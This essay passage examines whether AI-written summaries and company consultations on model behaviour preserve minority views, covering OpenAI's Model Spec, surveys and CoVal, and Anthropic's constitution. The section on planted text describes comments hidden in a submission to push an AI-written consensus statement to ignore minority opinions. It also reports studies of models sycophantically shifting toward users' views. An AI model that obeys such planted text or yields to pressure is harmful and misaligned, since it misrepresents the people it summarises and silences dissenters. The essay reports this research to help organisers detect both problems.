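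The gap was similar for all the models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, but given this similarity, there is little reason to assume that greater general ability will close the gap.

The ratings from the study's scoring model correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5. The model may have been least accurate on unusual opinions, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers also did not test summaries written by people. Human note-takers miss points too, as Singh found when comparing two readers, so we cannot tell whether a company would do better without the software.

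Zhu and colleagues also warn in their abstract that summaries may depend on the order of the opinions. But when they tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, the opinions near the beginning had no consistent advantage over those near the end. The evidence for a minority gap is therefore much stronger than that for an order effect.

These results are compatible with those of the Habermas Machine, because the two studies used different methods. Tessler and colleagues worked with small groups whose members could object to a draft. Zhu and colleagues had models summarise up to 1,000 opinions and asked no one to check the summaries. Either the critique stage or the size of the groups may explain the difference in results. Enríquez and colleagues, who argue for using AI to support deliberation, accept that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority views and that this will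 be hard to correct.

### Planted text and agreeable models

A participant could also try to make the software disregard minority views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a test with text planted to influence an AI-written consensus statement. The text includes claims that 87% of the public and 92% of experts support a proposal, and that there is no longer any need to weigh "outdated or minority opinions". A supporter of the release could hide similar claims in a long comment. A human note-taker would probably recognise them as an attempt at pressure, but a language model might treat them as evidence or as an instruction.

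A model may favour agreement even without interference. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions where people's values conflict. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and did poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for good reasons or under pressure. The researchers argue that AI systems should make disagreements visible. They tested conversations with individual users, so the results are only indirect evidence about software that reads a whole group's opinions.

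An organiser could check for both problems by rerunning the software with one person's text removed. If the summary stays the same without the physician's comment, it probably never included her objection. If the summary changes greatly without one supporter's comment, somebody should read that comment closely. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the organiser would need to run each version several times, which would be easy with twelve advisers.

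## How OpenAI and Anthropic have gathered judgements on model behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described in some detail how they decide what their models should do. Outsiders who want to know what became of a minority view mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, because they can't rerun a consultation without one adviser's comment to see what changes. The published accounts contain no controlled comparison of different ways to consult people, so they are better evidence of what the companies did than of how well it worked.

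### Staff comments on OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may comment on it or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and many more, including engineers, lawyers and policy staff, have given their opinions. A group from several departments approves the final changes.

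Many of the choices in OpenAI's Model Spec are value judgements. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer helps with the plan, and an answer that first raises ethical questions counts as a violation. A physician who has treated lung cancer might object, while a colleague might think a chatbot shouldn't lecture adults about a legal trade.

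OpenAI writes that "real consensus is often possible", especially when staff describe a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. This is plausible, since separating *p* and *t* would help the release panel in the same way. But "often" implies that staff sometimes fail to agree, and OpenAI does not report what happens then, who has objected in the past or what became of their objections. It also does not report whether employees can comment anonymously. If they can't, an engineer who dislikes a rule his manager proposed must criticise it under his own name or keep quiet.

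Letting everyone comment ensures that every employee is invited, but it does little about the other three points where views can be lost. An employee with doubts may stay silent, the approving group may disregard the comment, and a rejected proposal doesn't show in the final text. OpenAI could publish dissenting comments without changing the rule, much as the website for the July 2026 employee statement included signatories' own remarks alongside the shared wording.

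### A survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

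The participants worked separately, so they did not have to wait for a turn or contradict a colleague. But OpenAI included only people who could read English, and it chose the requests. Someone whose main concern was whether a company should release the model at all had no obvious place to raise it.

The Spec doesn't rank answers, so to compare it with people's rankings, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

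If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, as in OpenAI's later analysis of the survey, a person who ranked the answers at random would score 50%. The average could also be 80% even if a minority disagreed with the model most of the time, for example if 900 people agreed with it on 85% of pairs and the other 100 agreed on only 35%. OpenAI deliberately picked contested subjects, though, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

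Some of the agreement may have little to do with the Spec. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might have ranked an answer first because people generally like such answers, even where the Spec's wording didn't settle which answer was better.

### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or did not address each change. The researcher picked up points that the automated method missed, such as that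 participants would value a chatbot recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent.

The automated method tends to favour the majority, because a change that moves the ranking model closer to the judgements of 700 people and further from those of 300 can still improve average agreement. The other method could at least show how many people had given reasons against a change.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. How much people seem to agree depends partly on how an organiser asks. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 1,500 people described in their own words how a model should behave. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value came up in more than a quarter of the answers. A company that kept only the majority's requests from such answers would keep very little, though people may still care about values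 they did not mention.

The researchers then submitted the draft proposals for internal review. Reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others and decided against others on principle or because they were not feasible. It reported which changes it had adopted and which it had not, whereas Meta named no product or rule that it had changed after its 2025 forum.

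OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. Users cannot override the rules with the highest authority, which include those meant to prevent catastrophes and physical harm. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that matter most to people like the physician's patients.

Overruling the participants can be justified. They judged each answer in isolation, and OpenAI gives the example of people considering erotica without thinking about children's safety. Staff who have seen how users abuse a product may also know things that a thousand survey respondents do not. However, OpenAI did not show the participants its final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them. Asking them was probably feasible, because in earlier pilot studies OpenAI had asked around 1,000 people to review proposed rules as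 well as the model's behaviour.

Where people still disagree, OpenAI relies partly on personalisation, and it has raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults. A default is behaviour that a user can change, such as a chatbot's tone. Personalisation helps a minority who want something different for themselves, such as people who find friendly answers irritating and would rather have blunt ones. It would not help the physician, because no setting on her own account would reduce the risk to patients.

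### What CoVal keeps from each person

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) was designed to record why people preferred one answer to another. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to +10 (an answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. OpenAI released a dataset of all these criteria in January 2026.

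The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective to apply. They kept 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, roughly 15 per request. The full dataset contains all of them with their ratings, including criteria that conflict with each other. A shorter version, called the core, has at most four compatible criteria per request.

The researchers also used the criteria to score answers. In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds the following weight to its score:

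weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but a criterion with sixteen raters gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one.

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and 16 people rate the criterion "State the dangerous dose immediately". Twelve are thinking of a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, and rate it +8. The other four are thinking of someone who may harm themselves, and rate it −10. The mean is (12 × 8 − 4 × 10) / 16, or 3.5. Multiplying this by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, gives a weight of 7.

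| Ratings | Mean | Fourth root of number of raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people give +8, 4 people give −10 | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 people give +3, 8 people give +4 | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 person gives +10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The four objectors lower the weight, which would be 16 if everyone had given +8. But an answer that states the dose still gains points, and someone who sees only the weight cannot tell whether four people strongly objected or the whole group mildly approved. Researchers can recover the split from the individual ratings in the full dataset. A company that used the weights could print the share of negative ratings (25% here) next to each one.

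The last row of the table applies to criteria that participants wrote themselves. Nobody else saw these, so each was rated only by its author. If the physician added "Tell the user to phone a poisons service" and gave it +10, her suggestion would count for more than the criterion that 12 of 16 people strongly supported. The formula can therefore give a rare idea a lot of weight, but it cannot show whether other participants would have welcomed or hated it. Polis, by contrast, lets people vote on each other's statements.

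### The core version

The researchers used language models and human review to produce the core. They reworded every criterion as something an answer should do, merged duplicates, and selected up to four criteria for each request that had the highest average ratings and did not conflict. About 95% of the requests have four. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

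In one of their examples, the core gives no sign that participants disagreed about whether the chatbot should moralise. A manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, one criterion calls for a clear moral objection to discrimination, and another calls for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core. The core instead has criteria about warning the manager of the legal risks, challenging the stereotype, pointing out the business advantages of women in leadership and not encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men.

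Compatibility is also a matter of judgement. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core includes both keeping a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would see that affirmation as basic equality, but a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would not consider it neutral.

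Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted people's preferences. They had a language model write new answers to 140 of the requests, and recruited 982 people to rank three answers to each request they saw. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for both versions and both groups.

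The scores predicted the average of everyone's rankings better than they predicted one person's choices. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the average ranking, and the core put 76%. Averages are easier to predict because individual differences partly cancel out.

The core, with four criteria, did as well as the full version, with 15, but this doesn't show that minority views survived. The average ranking already gives little weight to people with unusual views, so leaving out their criteria need not lower the result. Testing what happens to minorities would require checking whether the scores predict the rankings of people who rated a criterion negatively. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for separate groups and under different weightings. They present CoVal as a research tool and warn against treating a high score as proof that an answer is good.

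### The writing of Anthropic's constitution

A few people wrote the constitution that Anthropic announced on 22 January in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), and they asked others to comment rather than averaging survey responses. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and led the revision of a draft from autumn 2025. In the acknowledgements, Askell and colleagues credit three other main contributors, nearly 40 further employees and 17 outside commenters.

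A rare argument can survive more easily when a small group of authors decides what to include than when each principle must reach a set level of support. In Anthropic's earlier experiment with a public constitution, a principle needed the support of about 85% of each opinion group. The physician would have needed to persuade only Askell and her co-authors, but they were just as free to ignore her, and readers would not have known she had tried.

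Askell and colleagues acknowledge some objections to their approach. They find it uncomfortable to ask Claude to accept human correction when its own ethics might disagree. They also write that many "good, wise, and reasonable humans" disagree with Anthropic's strategy, and that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. However, they do not attribute these criticisms to particular commenters or report which suggestions they turned down.

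The acknowledgements don't show what the outside commenters thought of the draft, though readers could easily mistake the 17 names for endorsements. One commenter is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without promising not to criticise it. Anthropic was evidently willing to hear from someone known for criticising an AI company, but he may have liked the draft, disliked it or objected to a single paragraph.

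Several Claude models also commented on the drafts and wrote the first version of some passages. Anthropic had trained these models according to its earlier ideas about how Claude should behave, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ideas in the drafts are right. An objection might be more informative. Askell and colleagues write that they want to know if Claude disagrees and hope to develop more formal ways of asking.

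### Who commented from outside

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues at the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on the safety of online platforms, looked up the 17 outsiders for *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*. Almost all were men, and nearly all of those whose background the researchers could identify were white. All were based in the United States or Europe. The researchers found no human rights expert, and nobody who seemed to represent a perspective from Asia, Africa or South America.

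The researchers relied on public profiles and say their descriptions are approximate. Sex and nationality also do not reveal what someone thinks of a draft. The list includes a bishop, a priest and researchers who work on AI risk, and these people may disagree about a good deal. But Anthropic did not choose them at random, and people in the same social or professional circles tend to raise the same points.

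Wimmer and colleagues argue that a panel with a wider range of backgrounds would have cost little compared with building the model. They recommend working directly with communities that the technology will affect, and using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to define terms such as "harm", which the constitution leaves undefined. These changes would mainly help keep minority views from being lost when the panel is chosen. The people writing the constitution would still decide what to do with the panel's comments.

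### Dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups

Anthropic has since consulted a wider range of people. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes the company's conversations with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wanted to learn how these traditions think good character develops, and what might keep an AI system from giving way under pressure. It hoped the conversations might influence the constitution, Claude's training and the choice of behaviours to test. Anthropic says it does not intend to align Claude with any single tradition.

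According to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026), one of these meetings brought about 15 Christian leaders to Anthropic's headquarters for two days in March. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves. Participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought Anthropic's interest was genuine. Those who were unconvinced may have been less willing to talk to a reporter, and a company can be sincerely interested in advice without following it.

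Religious leaders invited by Anthropic may not mention the views of members of their religion who disagree with them. Christians, for example, disagree among themselves about suicide, sexuality and the authority of their clergy. Anthropic could learn more about these disagreements by asking each guest which of their opinions other members of the same tradition would dispute.

Most of what participants said is not public, so outsiders cannot trace a particular objection from the conversation to a decision. Anthropic does describe how one idea developed. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to other people's role in moral development. A mentor can act as an external conscience when someone feels pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model might benefit from something similar.

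Researchers gave Claude a tool that it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and often noted its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several of Anthropic's internal tests. The company did not give figures in its announcement.

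The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. They could separate the two by giving some copies of Claude a tool that returns a neutral sentence, such as one stating the date, at the same point in the task. If those copies improved just as much, the content of the reminder would probably not matter.

The experiment shows that Anthropic's researchers can take up an idea from a conversation with outsiders. But the scholars' discussion suggested a way to do something the company already wanted, which was to make Claude misbehave less often. A guest who thought that nobody should build such a system, or that Claude should never counsel the bereaved, would be asking Anthropic to change its aims. No internal test could settle whether it should, and the company has not reported how it handled such objections.

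Anthropic has also surveyed users on a much larger scale. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries who answered a question about what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. In a sample that large, even a view held by one user in a thousand should turn up about 80 times. However, a survey of users leaves out people who refuse to use AI and people affected by others' use of chatbots. The foreword's examples are also all appreciative, such as that of a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother.

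### Who has the last word

Some critics are more concerned with who makes the decision than with whom the companies ask. David Jay, who reviewed the constitution for Wimmer and colleagues, called it "a document about values, but not about governance". It covers at length what Claude should care about, but includes no procedure for people outside Anthropic to contest or revise those values. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, AI constitutions differ from legal ones in that they do not come from a democratic process and no independent body settles disputes over what they mean.

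In University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that words such as "constitution" may mislead people by suggesting public accountability where the usual mechanisms for it don't exist. Huq thinks companies benefit from the confusion, although they may be entirely sincere. Askell and colleagues say they meant the word partly in the sense of a person's constitution, or basic nature. But they also give the document final authority over any guideline that conflicts with it, which is closer to the legal meaning.

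OpenAI also keeps the final decision, since its staff chose which of the survey's proposals to adopt. Neither company has promised to accept the recommendations of the people it consults. One reason not to is that a thousand survey respondents or 15 clergy are unelected, just as the company's managers are. The companies could still promise to respond to the proposals they receive, as the Snohomish County council did for its assembly.

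By August 2026, Anthropic was seeking advice on rewriting Claude's constitution. In Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen describes a two-day session in which a small group of guests had "serious time with key decision-makers". Cowen thought the company should borrow more from case law, in which rules develop through decisions about particular disputes. He also wanted a panel of different AI systems to check whether Claude was following its constitution. The panel would refer concerns to a board of human adjudicators, which would resemble an independent judiciary and have authority over changes and remedies.

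If outsiders could bring cases, the physician could take her objection to such a board after the authors had rejected it. Judges in common-law countries publish dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt. Cowen does not discuss dissents in the post, but a board that published them would keep a record of the losing arguments.

Cowen was free to publish his advice, so readers will be able to compare it with the next version of the constitution. They can compare the other guests' advice only if those guests or Anthropic publish it.
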